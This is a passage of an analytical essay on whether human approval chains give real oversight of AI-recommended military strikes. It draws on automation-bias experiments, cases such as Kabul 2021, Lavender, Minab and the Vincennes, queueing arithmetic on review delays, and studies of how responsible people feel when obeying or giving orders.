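Sending a case to a higher commander can still help a lot if that headquarters has its own sources, which make its review more independent. Staff who expect difficult questions from above may also check a date before they send the file. In both cases, someone looks at information that was not in the original summary.

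### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers miss some errors they could have caught, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. They call the opposite tendency, rejecting automated advice that deserves trust, algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how advice affects people's identification of aircraft, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using details such as the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

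Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after an AI's advice. The statistical model predicts that they would do so 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make approvers too trusting of AI. But the advice was often right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

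Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors. They looked at the easier pictures, on which participants could check the advice against a guide, and at the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI, they estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1. For the public the estimate is 18.2 percent, with an interval of 15.0 to 21.3. (The unadjusted rates in the study, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

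The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, but it helps a real approver only if somebody provides the test results.

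By the study's measure, cadets and the public both rejected good advice from the AI far more often than they followed bad advice, and the cadets did no better than the public. The measure is rough, because people who keep their own answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

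The comparison cannot show that military training caused the cadets' better results. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public's low accuracy gave them good reason to listen to advice.

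There are two more reasons not to apply the 8.3 percent to a strike cell. To measure mistakes fairly, the researchers had to leave out the harder pictures, in which an essential feature was hidden and so nobody could check the advice. Those pictures resemble the half of errors that the three reviewers could not see in their summary. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from being misled by it, whereas an officer using Maven normally sees the yellow box around the truck before forming an opinion about it.

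The task also could not reveal errors of omission, such as overlooking a hospital because no alert appeared. Each participant worked alone for a few minutes, with no superior waiting for an answer. Long use may also matter, because an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may be badly prepared to notice that the next one is wrong.

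Researchers can make the task more realistic, as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, did by using a detailed replica of an AI system for military targeting. But participants still know that nobody will die if they are wrong and that no enemy will escape if they take too long.

### Kabul, August 2021

Approval chains made serious mistakes before AI recommended targets, which makes it harder to say how much AI adds to them. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended him as a target.

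Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence officers expected another attack and had reports that it might involve a white Toyota. Analysts noticed Ahmadi's car at a place they associated with Islamic State and followed it by drone for about eight hours. They saw men load containers into it and thought these held explosives, though they probably held water. Commanders approved the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous", but the Pentagon admitted its mistake in September.

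Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. The drone video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

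Several people followed the car for most of a day, far longer than is possible with most dynamic targets. Their judgments were not independent in the way the calculation requires, because they started from the same warning and watched the same video. Another approver with the same briefing would probably have mistaken it for a car bomb too. Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view, which could add some independence. It might have worked if that person had asked who owned the car or where the driver worked, and had some way of finding out.

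The Kabul strike also shows why a bad strike by a force that uses AI is not in itself evidence against the AI. But if the warning about the Toyota had instead been a software recommendation, the same habit of mind could have kept people from questioning it.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegation that approval of AI recommendations became a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* described a system called Lavender, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Before adding a name to the target list, an officer checked only whether the person was male. If Lavender proposed a woman, the officer assumed it had made a mistake, because the groups had no known female operatives.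 A second program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted staff when the man arrived home, and the army then attacked him there. A separate system, the Gospel, reportedly recommended buildings.

Shoker and Dorsey repeat the claim that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000 people. At that speed, one soldier could go through the whole list in about 206 hours.

The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to an article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase of a target's "life cycle". In later stages, by this account, other staff corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers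 examine the facts as well as the law.

Kahn and colleagues think the first reports about checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and conclude that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Wolf leaves open whether the army used the systems as reported and treats the account as an illustration.

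If the magazine's account is right, the check of a target's sex was nearly useless, and more time would not have improved it much. It could reveal an error only when the target was a woman. A man who had the same name as a militant, or had bought a militant's old phone, would pass no matter how many officers repeated the check. In a useful check, officers would have examined what connected the man to Hamas and whether anything outside Lavender's data supported the connection.

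If the army's account is right, different people carried out several checks. The value of those checks would depend on what information each person had, since an analyst who corroborates a recommendation using the phone records it was based on adds little. Public evidence does not settle which account is more accurate, and practice may have varied between units and over time.

The threshold deserves as much attention as the 20 seconds, because lowering it adds the people about whom the evidence is weakest. A commander who lowers it from, say, 90 to 80 makes a decision about thousands of people without seeing any of their names, and a lawyer who reviews the names one at a time might never learn of the change.

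### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Investigators have established more about the building than about the decision to attack it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the missile was a Tomahawk cruise missile and that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built.

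UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, while The New Republic reports at least 175.

Whether AI played any part is much less certain. US forces used Maven heavily in the campaign, but that does not show that the software nominated, ranked or even displayed this building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI "did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence", but argues that AI carried it into operations at great speed and scale and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

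That could be true, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. The argument holds only if AI handled this target and its speed prevented a check. If the school was on an approved target list before the war, lawyers and commanders could have had plenty of time, and the failure would be that nobody updated the file. If staff added it that morning, the argument about speed is much stronger.

Outdated intelligence, which Lieutenant Colonel Fecteau considers a more likely cause than AI, is hard for a chain of approvers to catch. If the file described the building as part of the naval base, a lawyer would have found a military objective, a weapons specialist would have matched a missile to it, and a commander would have seen a low estimate of civilian harm. Each conclusion follows from that description. A satellite picture from 2016 or later would have shown the wall, but someone would still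 have had to ask what was behind it. Software might have helped by comparing old and new pictures and flagging buildings whose surroundings had changed since an analyst last examined them.

Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports a version of that warning even if AI had no part in it, because the people who validated the attack either did not look at the evidence that would have stopped it or did not have it.

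An investigator would need the targeting software's records to find out what role AI played. Those records would have to show who or what nominated the building, which sources its file cited, when an analyst last updated that file, and what each approver opened before agreeing. If Maven handled the target, some of these records may exist, since the approvals would have passed through it.

### AI tools for military lawyers

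Armed forces are also trying AI in legal review. The software company VISIMO has worked with West Point on an Air Force-funded tool to help judge advocates review targets faster. Heit and Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, described it to Federal News Network when it was still a proof of concept. The developers planned to train it on targeting packages, the same images and slides that lawyers read. Nasu hoped it would direct lawyers to the information that matters and reduce their mistakes. Heit said the tool would not order a strike, but it might report that it had verified an attack as the right step under the law, and a person would then decide.

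A program that checks the same package as the lawyer is in effect another reviewer of the same summary. In the earlier calculation, adding a fourth reviewer who also misses 20 percent of visible errors would reduce the share of errors that get through from 50.4 percent to about 50.1 percent. The benefit would be larger if the only other reviewer were a tired lawyer, since software can detect a missing date or conflicting coordinates. But it can also make the lawyer less careful. If one program has labelled the factory a rocket workshop and a second reports that the attack is lawful, the lawyer appears to have two findings in favour of the attack, though both depend on the same label.

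If lawyers approved past attacks on misidentified buildings and nobody discovered the mistakes, software trained on those packages will also learn to treat such files as normal.

Heit's own example suggests a better use, which is to compare every target automatically with the no-strike list. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Heit attributes this to a mistake with the coordinates and thinks that another review might have prevented it. According to the US military's investigation, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters shortly before firing. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. An automatic comparison would have caught it, and the program need not contain any AI. It adds a check because it uses information from outside the target's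 file. It would not have helped at Minab unless someone had put the school on the list.

According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon claims that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a body set up to reduce civilian harm, developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. The Pentagon also says that an AI assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not make a check more accurate.

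The layer's value will depend on where its data comes from. A map of schools that local officials or aid groups keep current could show that a building is now a school when a military file still lists it as a barracks. A layer built from the same outdated file would repeat the error. Somebody also has to maintain the layer, and the centre's staff fell from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

Such tools could also change what the law requires. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology that makes further precautions feasible can raise the standard by which others judge an attack. If a headquarters can compare a ten-year-old description of a building with last week's picture in a few seconds, its lawyer has a good reason to object when nobody has done so.

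## Whether a long approval chain costs too much time

Asking someone to check an old description of a building takes time, and sending the case to another commander takes more. People who want shorter approval chains think that armed forces often cannot afford this. Their argument runs:

1. Each level of approval adds delay.
2. Some targets and threats last only minutes.
3. Delay therefore costs lives or missions.
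4. Armed forces should therefore let lower-ranking commanders approve attacks, or automate the approval.

The argument has influenced policy. In 2025 an official said slow approvals under Biden were one reason for letting commanders strike designated terrorists outside war zones without seeking Washington's approval for each strike.

An extra approver does not always add much delay. In the Baghdad task force where specialists voted with table tennis paddles, everyone considered the strike at once, so adding a specialist delayed the decision only if that person was slower than all the others. A general in another country is likely to add more delay, especially if it is the middle of the night there.

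### Transmission, waiting and deliberation

The delay between a request to attack and an answer has three parts. *Transmission* is the time it takes to send information to the approver and the decision back to the crew. *Waiting* is the time the request spends in line while the approver deals with something else. *Deliberation* is the time the approver and advisers spend examining the case. Staff also need time beforehand to gather the intelligence.

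AI has mostly shortened the time it takes to gather and send target data. In Project Convergence, a series of Army exercises in autumn 2020, AI detected possible targets in satellite pictures, and the data reached artillery batteries in "tens of seconds" instead of the usual "tens of minutes". General John Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, gave those figures (Breaking Defense, 2021). A person still approved each attack. Before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by CSIS.

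AI can shorten deliberation by putting the right evidence in front of the approver, as Palantir's engineers tried to do with software that looks for civilians in and around a proposed target. Deliberation can also get shorter because the approver trusts the software and checks less, which is automation bias. Both make the decision faster, so measuring speed alone cannot show which one occurred.

Waiting time is harder to shorten, because a better target file does not make a busy general available sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff spend 40 minutes gathering and sending information about a truck, the request waits 15 minutes, and the general spends 5 minutes reviewing it. Software that gathers and sends the information ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 24, of which 15 are waiting. Halving the general's review would save only another two and a half minutes,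 and would leave less time to notice a mistake, such as a crane misidentified as a truck.

### How faster software can lengthen the wait

In that example the general's workload stays the same, but software that finds targets faster also sends the general more of them. According to General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, the pace of operations in Afghanistan around 2010 depended partly on how fast staff could gather and analyse data. Lyngaas reports that as the amount of data grew, more people were needed to review and approve targets.

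A simple queue illustrates how sharply the wait can grow. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real headquarters. A cell reviews one target at a time and takes 6 minutes on average, so it can review 10 an hour. Targets arrive at random moments, the length of a review varies randomly, and the cell takes targets in the order they arrive. In the standard model of such a queue:

average hours from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (targets the cell can review per hour − targets that arrive per hour)

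| Targets arriving per hour | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 12 | No stable average: the backlog keeps growing |

The review itself takes 6 minutes in every row, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay because the cell then has almost no spare capacity to clear a backlog when several targets arrive together. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows by about two targets every hour, so after ten hours about 20 targets are waiting and a new one will wait about two hours. Real staff would probably review urgent targets first, which shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the others.

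A commander whose cell receives 12 targets an hour has four choices, each with a cost:

| Choice | Average time at the cell | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second cell, which takes half the targets | 15 minutes | Twice as many trained reviewers |
| Cut the average review from 6 minutes to 4 | 20 minutes | A third of the checking time |
| Set the software to send only 8 targets an hour | 30 minutes | Some valid targets never reach a reviewer |
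| Delegate 4 of the 12 to lower-ranking commanders | 30 minutes | Those 4 still need reviewers, who may know less |

Reviewing each target faster is probably the most tempting choice, because nobody has to ask for more staff or change an order. It can also happen without anyone deciding on it, if reviewers start to hurry when they see the list of targets growing.

The same arithmetic can test whether each level adds delay. If all 8 targets an hour must pass through a second cell of the same speed, the average time doubles to an hour. If the first cell refers only one target an hour, the second cell adds about 7 minutes for that target and no delay for the other seven. This assumes, optimistically, that the senior reviewers have no other work. A chain can therefore have many levels and still be quick, provided that few cases go all the way up.

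### Reported delays and claimed savings

The longest delays on record come from campaigns without today's AI. In NATO's Kosovo campaign of 1999, more than a dozen countries had a say in what to bomb, and approval of fixed targets took 14 days on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*. The magazine also describes a strike that took only 19 minutes without automating the decision. It was fast because a controller was close enough to identify the target, could see it clearly, and had authority, under orders written earlier, to release strikes on certain kinds of target in that location.

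Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, as saying planners told him that approval could take more than 45 days during operations against Islamic State in Syria in 2015. The figure is second-hand and describes how long approval could take, not how long it usually took. The article also includes the question "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?", which bluntly makes the case against delay.

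There is no good count of the escapes that approval delays have caused or the bad strikes they have prevented. *From Sensor to Shooter* mentions reports in the New Yorker and the Washington Post that approval delays in Afghanistan may have let some Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders escape. To blame an escape on delay, an investigator would have to show that the man was there, that a prompt strike would have hit him, and that the approver had no good reason to hesitate. Prevented strikes are at least as hard to count, because commanders may drop weak proposals before a superior sees them.

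Targets that turn up at short notice are common. In Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, American aircrews received their targets after take-off 80 percent of the time, according to *An Air War Like No Other* (Grant, 2002). But an aircraft can circle for a long time, so many of those targets may have been open to attack for much longer than a few minutes. Even the team in charge of time-sensitive targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had to assess the danger to civilians before a strike, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an article from the air command's own public affairs office.

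The claims about AI are more impressive, and most come from people who ran or promoted the systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI could now do in seconds work that once took hours or even days. In the same statement, which CSET quotes, he said that humans would always make the final decisions. If so, the seconds presumably refer to the work before the decision. An unnamed official at the agency that produced Maven's image-recognition models told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the claim, but "targeting" could mean anything from finding a target to striking it.

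The best-known staffing figure, a cell of 20 people matching one of more than two thousand, comes from Probasco, who relied on interviews with people she does not name and also watched one exercise. The figure compares numbers of staff, not time taken. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people split those decisions equally and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Requiring two people to agree on every target would cut that to 36 seconds.

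Figures from the Iran war do not measure approval times either. Task & Purpose reports that Stanley said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. An article in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, based on 1,000 strikes in a day. That figure would be correct if one person approved all the targets, one after another, on the day of the strikes. Ten approvers working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each target, and longer if commanders had approved some targets before the war.

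### Counterfire and missile defence

Artillery duels offer one of the strongest arguments for a short chain. In reactive counterfire, a radar tracks incoming shells or rockets back to the weapon that fired them, and the defenders fire at that spot before its crew can leave. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer writing for the Lieber Institute, describes a target 50 kilometres away, which a rocket takes about a minute to reach. Staff need, at best, another one or two minutes to validate the detection, check that no friendly aircraft is in the way, get approval and send the order. If the enemy crew drives off after three minutes, a single call to a higher headquarters can make the rocket arrive too late.

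Even in counterfire, approval may not be the slowest part. According to Ezekannagha, the main limits on speed are validation and deconfliction, which includes keeping rockets away from friendly aircraft. Staff must coordinate with everyone else who uses the airspace, sometimes with data that people update by hand. Removing an approver would save little time if staff still had to locate a helicopter. ASTARTE, one of the AI systems she examines, produces a live picture of the airspace, so it could speed up counterfire without changing who approves it.

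The law is also easier to apply to counterfire than to most attacks. Enemy artillery is a military objective by its nature, and commanders can decide in advance how to attack each type of target. Ezekannagha reads the Pentagon's Law of War Manual as letting subordinates make such decisions unless a commander directs otherwise. On her reading, very short timelines can also justify fewer precautions if people act in good faith. But a commander may not leave the decision to whoever is operating the software, qualified or not. She also thinks operators must be able to edit the attack that the software proposes. In the second part of her Lieber Institute analysis, she argues that if operators can only accept the proposal, the software effectively makes the judgement about distinction or proportionality, even if a person formally authorises the attack.

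A radar fix shows where a weapon was when it fired, but not whether the weapon is still there or whether a school is next door. Staff must therefore get that information from another source within a minute or two, or the commander must have decided beforehand what to do without it.

If intelligence officers find the same battery a day before it fires, staff have time to study its surroundings, check the no-strike list and look for a safer way to attack. Ezekannagha concludes that the law expects more of them when they have that time. Software that makes those checks faster raises the expectation further. Having only three minutes to decide in an artillery duel does not excuse a careless decision about a gun that has stood in the same barn all week.

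Missile defence leaves even less time. Protective systems on armoured vehicles stop incoming anti-tank rockets within milliseconds, and weapons that shoot down artillery shells act within seconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that an interceptor in space could perhaps hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. He gave this as an example of why the directive on autonomous weapons needs updating, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The directive already exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

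Americans for Responsible Innovation wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack people, vehicles, ships or aircraft and the attack. Its proposal would exempt interceptors and let commanders obtain waivers. The figure draws partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. The drivers understood little of their surroundings in the first three seconds, and extra time helped them less after about seven. Five seconds may be enough for an operator to notice something odd on a screen, but it is too short to find out whether a factory makes furniture or rockets.

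Most planned strikes can wait longer than missile defence, which has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A bridge, for example, will normally still be there tomorrow. A two-week wait can still help the enemy, for instance if it is moving troops across the bridge every night. It can also make an attack less safe, because the intelligence becomes older before the attack is approved. The Law of War Manual lists reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals among the possible precautions, so a slow chain may need to repeat some of its checks at the end.

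### The USS Vincennes

A short approval chain can also lead to the wrong people being killed. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The rules of engagement let Captain Will Rogers defend his ship against an aircraft that showed hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot.

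The official account is Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five to decide. The plane had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was flying towards his ship, and did not answer warnings. A crew member picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft, and announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre disputed the identification.

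Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three others believed the same, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was actually climbing inside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first mistaken report and the decision.

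Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was still a matter for human judgement. By his account its sensor data were accurate, so the error about altitude arose somewhere between the sensors and the captain.

Crowe doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, and concluded that Rogers had no other prudent course, given what he believed. But Crowe was hardly impartial, since he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, and the investigation contradicted both claims.

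A longer approval chain would not necessarily have saved the airliner. It was closing at five or six miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to act before it came much nearer than ten miles. A superior relying only on the ship's reports would have heard about a descending F-14. To help, the superior would have needed separate information, such as word from the airport, within those few minutes.

Earlier decisions contributed to the time pressure. Crowe noted that the ship's long-range radar normally gave its crew more time to react, but that operating close to an airfield could take away much of that extra time. Commanders who want a captain to have more than five minutes may have to keep the ship farther from the airport. Crowe also recommended clearer displays of crucial information, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

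### When delay is the purpose

People who defend referral to higher authority argue that it is sometimes meant to provide time for reflection. In British targeting doctrine, as *War on the Rocks* describes it, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might divide a coalition or turn a neutral group into an enemy. A lieutenant colonel in a strike cell is less likely than officials in the capital to know what an ally's foreign minister said that morning.

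The article gives the example of an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths. Intelligence officers have identified him in a compound, and the expected harm to civilians is within the limits. But he is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end those talks. A quick approval by someone unaware of the talks could prolong the war.

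Then the man prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. He may be gone before a policy adviser has finished thinking, and if he escapes he may kill more people. Not deciding in time therefore has the same effect as deciding to let him go. *War on the Rocks* accepts that Western forces need to keep up with their adversaries, but warns against removing the oversight that helps those forces keep allies and public support.

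Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many bad strikes the review stops and how many valid targets escape in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, an extra hour of review stops 3 bad strikes out of every 100 proposed and lets 10 valid targets escape. If the targets are launchers about to fire on a city, the ten that escape could kill far more people than the three bad strikes would have. If they are warehouses, few or none will escape, and the extra hour will do little harm. No armed force publishes either number, and both would vary with the kind of target and the quality of the review.

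The argument from speed is therefore strongest for fleeting threats that a lower-ranking commander can identify as well as a superior could. Delegating the decision is riskier when only the superior has information that would change it. In the example of the ceasefire talks, the superior could order the strike cell not to attack this man without asking. That would avoid hurried referrals for everyone else on the list, but the order might reveal to the strike cell that someone was talking to him.

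## Who is responsible when many people approved

The other common charge against long approval chains is that they leave nobody responsible. If five people agreed to a bad strike, each can point to the other four. People usually call this diffusion of responsibility, but the phrase covers four separate claims:

- each person takes less care, because others are checking too;
- each person feels less responsible for the result;
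- nobody meets the legal test for punishment;
- investigators cannot reconstruct who decided what.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a commander may feel terrible about a strike for which no court would convict him, even though investigators know exactly who approved it. Experiments can test the claims about care and feelings, while the claims about liability and records depend on the law and on what armed forces write down.

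### Whether people check less carefully in a team

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for it with simulated mammogram reading, in which participants searched images for rare targets. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one partner after the other. When the later inspector could see the earlier one's marks, the later inspector spent significantly less time searching. Cymek found no loafing when the marks were hidden.

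In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. But Cymek also describes a study in which partners simultaneously checked the decisions of an automated system in a chemical plant. They checked so much less that together they did not check significantly more decisions than one person alone.

An analyst who reviews software's recommendations is closer to the participants in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were right for the first three quarters of the session, but then the robot missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

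Both groups searched almost all of every board and did not rush. The researchers suspect that the people working with the robot paid less attention to what they looked at. If so, a log showing that an officer had a picture open for two minutes would not show whether the officer had paid enough attention to it.

However, the robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly, so the robot and a student together would have found about 94. A student working alone would have found about 81, if the five defects the robot missed were typical. A chain can therefore catch more errors even when the people in it take less care. This depends on whether the robot is good at the job and whether the defects are visible to anyone who looks.

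### How responsible people feel for orders

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that 65 percent of his volunteers would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. As *Obedience induces agentic shifts* explains, Milgram thought they had handed their sense of agency to the person in charge, a change he called the "agentic shift". But people who say they were only following orders may simply want to avoid blame.

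The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues therefore added an indirect measure. People tend to judge the time between a key press and a tone as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. Using this measure, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) found evidence that following orders weakens the sense of agency.

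Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied people who give orders. They tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In each round the agent pressed a key that either gave the victim a real, painful shock or did nothing. A shock earned the agent five cents. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander decided and gave the order, and also earned the money.

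Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, added a role that is common in long chains, the person who only passes an order on. In one of their experiments, 48 people sent orders either to another person or to a simple robot, which then pressed the button. After both experiments, participants rated how responsible they had felt:

| Role | Average rating | Experiment |
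|---|---|---|
| Chose freely and gave the shock | 89% | 2018 |
| Ordered a robot to act | 86.2% | 2022 |
| Ordered a person to act | 81.5% | 2018 |
| Ordered a person to act | 75.6% | 2022 |
| Passed on someone else's order | 55.8% | 2022 |
| Carried out an order | 41% | 2018 |

The people who made the decision accepted most of the responsibility, while those who relayed or obeyed it accepted much less. In an approval chain, the commander with engagement authority is like the people who decided, and an officer who forwards a file that someone else has endorsed is closer to those who relayed the decision.

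The 2018 time estimates are less reassuring about commanders. Agents judged the gap to be 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the order (477) or watched someone else decide (475), so by this measure giving the order gave them no more sense of having acted than watching did. Participants also chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, about 32 in 60 rounds compared with 29.

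Participants felt more responsible when a robot carried out their order than when a person did. This is weak evidence against the fear that machines make commanders feel detached. But the robot did exactly as it was told, unlike an autonomous drone that selects its own target.

The evidence on soldiers is mixed. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all men. Orders weakened the civilians' sense of agency but had no significant effect on the cadets', which was already lower when they were free to choose. In a further study of 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates, orders weakened the sense of agency only among the senior cadets.

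The researchers suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore a sense of agency that military life has weakened. That would help approval chains, since officers run them. But the study compared different people at a single point in time instead of following the same cadets for five years. The senior cadets also did not differ significantly from the junior ones when free to choose.

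*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) reports a weaker sense of agency under orders for both agents and commanders, but no difference in brain activity between soldiers and civilians after statistical correction. The study had only 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues explicitly told 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians that they could refuse orders to give shocks. The cadets refused less often than the civilians and had a weaker sense of agency when they did refuse.

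All these experiments differ from a strike because the participants knew that the victim had done nothing wrong, whereas an officer who approves an attack normally believes that the target is an enemy. The experiments also did not test whether a fourth or fifth approver makes the others feel less responsible. In the 2022 experiment, people who felt more responsible when free to choose ordered fewer shocks, so feeling responsible may restrain people.

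### Who could face punishment for an invented strike

Suppose an army buys software that finds rocket stores in satellite pictures, and the software labels a village clinic as a rocket store. The vendor assumes the army's analysts will check every label. An analyst has read the vendor's claim that the labels are 95 percent accurate, and passes this label on without opening the latest picture. A lawyer reads the analyst's report and advises that the law permits attacking a rocket store there. The commander approves the strike because the lawyer has no objection, and the strike kills nine patients.

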